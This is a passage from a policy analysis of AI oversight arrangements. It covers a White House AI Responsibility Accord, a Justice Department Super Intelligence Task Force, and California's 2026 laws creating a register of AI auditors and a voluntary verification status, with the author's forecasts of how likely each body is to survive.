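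The Justice Department has already written Clayton's group into one of its procedures. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a memo of 13 October that set up a task force inside the department, partly to serve as its main point of contact with the group. This is a real reference by another body, but it fails the crossing-out test because the department could deal with another White House office just as well. Under the memo, the new task force also took over the work of an AI task force that the attorney general had announced only nine months earlier, in January.

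The Accord overlaps with existing arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions the president's June 2026 order for voluntary government reviews of models before release. The centre at NIST tests models under its own agreements. California's law on safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice already cover internal controls. At least four of the six signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they can discuss best practice without the White House. The Accord's main additions are a role for the companies' boards and a promise by all six companies to hire an outside auditor.

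Of the five outcomes used here for AI bodies, dormancy looks the most likely for the Accord, with perhaps a 60% chance by the end of 2029. The text would stay online and the companies would keep whatever audits they needed for other reasons, but officials and executives would stop meeting to review them. The 2023 White House commitments faded in much this way after a change of president, and the Accord is just as closely tied to the president who signed it. Absorption looks the next most likely, if a law takes over the audits. The Super Intelligence Force may become dormant sooner, because its only known deadline passes in February and its leaders have other work.

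The Accord could plausibly do better than that. The 2023 commitments had no schedule for hiring auditors. The signatories also have a strong interest in showing that self-policing works, since Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and may want binding rules. That pressure could keep the meetings going for the rest of Trump's term.

Several events would raise the Accord's chances:

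- All six companies name their auditors by the end of January and commit to yearly audits.
- An insurer or a federal purchasing office starts asking for the auditors' reports.
- The Super Intelligence Force gets a budget and full-time staff, or its report gives a permanent agency the job of following up.

A deadline that passed without a new date would lower them. So would a signatory that dropped out and lost nothing by it.

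### California's register of AI auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency will run. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits in the state that cover the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

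The second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary status, called "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can show the agency that they know how to assess AI risks. These organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. The first reports are still some way off, because they can't be due until at least a year after the agency approves an organisation.

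Neither law makes developers hire an auditor. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning of the wording is unclear. Companies will have much more reason to pay for audits if a judge gives one real weight.

Another new law does create some demand. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Their auditors would probably have to register. But checking how a chatbot treats a 14-year-old takes different skills from testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon. So the register could be heavily used for years and do very little about the dangers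 that the AI safety institutes study.

AB 1405 had failed a year earlier. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that the programme would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year to run (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, wrote to the committee to oppose the bill. It was still in committee at the end of August 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence*). By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the two laws (KultureGeek, *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA*).

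The cost estimate is for an earlier version of AB 1405, which also included a separate fund for enrolling auditors. Such a fund can protect a programme from ordinary budget cuts, but if it depends on registration fees, a small market for audits would leave the register short of money. The 2027 state budget will be better evidence than the estimate or the text of the law.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date for the register, but the later date seems more likely because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also gives it. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on three possible requirements for the leading developers: on-site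 auditors, outside checks of their safety filings, and an emergency "kill switch" for their models. Making any of these compulsory would require a change in the law.

California will have a new governor before the register opens. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* notes that Newsom's last term ends in January 2027. His successor could cancel the executive order, which would delay some of the work by about a year, but could not cancel the laws without the legislature. A governor who disliked the register could still give it few staff, so opening on time would be only modest evidence of support.

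The new auditors will have to work alongside accountants, who have audited companies for much longer. Licensed accountants automatically meet some of AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement for them. Under SB 813, the agency must also let companies reuse audits based on standards such as NIST's risk framework or ISO 42001 where the requirements are similar enough. This saves money and makes it easy for the big accounting firms to enter the market. If they did most of the audits, the accountancy board could in practice take over much of the supervision.

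The federal government is a bigger threat. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also raised the possibility of withholding broadband funds from states with onerous ones. The national law that the White House proposed in March 2026 would still let state governments decide how they buy and use AI. California could therefore preserve part of the audit market by requiring its own suppliers to get audits.

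The register will most likely continue under its own name inside the Government Operations Agency, and there is perhaps a 75% chance that it will still be operating at the end of 2030. It has a host and a basis in law, and it will stay in place unless someone removes it. The voluntary status is less secure. If few customers care about it, few auditors will apply for it, and it could become dormant while the register continues.

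A law requiring outside checks of developers' safety filings would strengthen both parts most, because the largest AI companies would then need qualified auditors every year. A court ruling or an insurer that rewarded audits would also help. The most serious setback would be a federal law overriding California's, followed by a budget that left the agency unable to staff the programme. If no organisation has applied for the voluntary status a year after applications open, that part can reasonably be called dormant.

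The White House Accord could give California's auditors some of their first large customers. The six companies are supposed to choose auditors by the end of December 2026, four months before California's criteria are due. If those auditors later apply for the state's approval, they will already have experience with the most advanced models. If they don't apply, customers and legislators will want to know whether they could have met California's independence rules.
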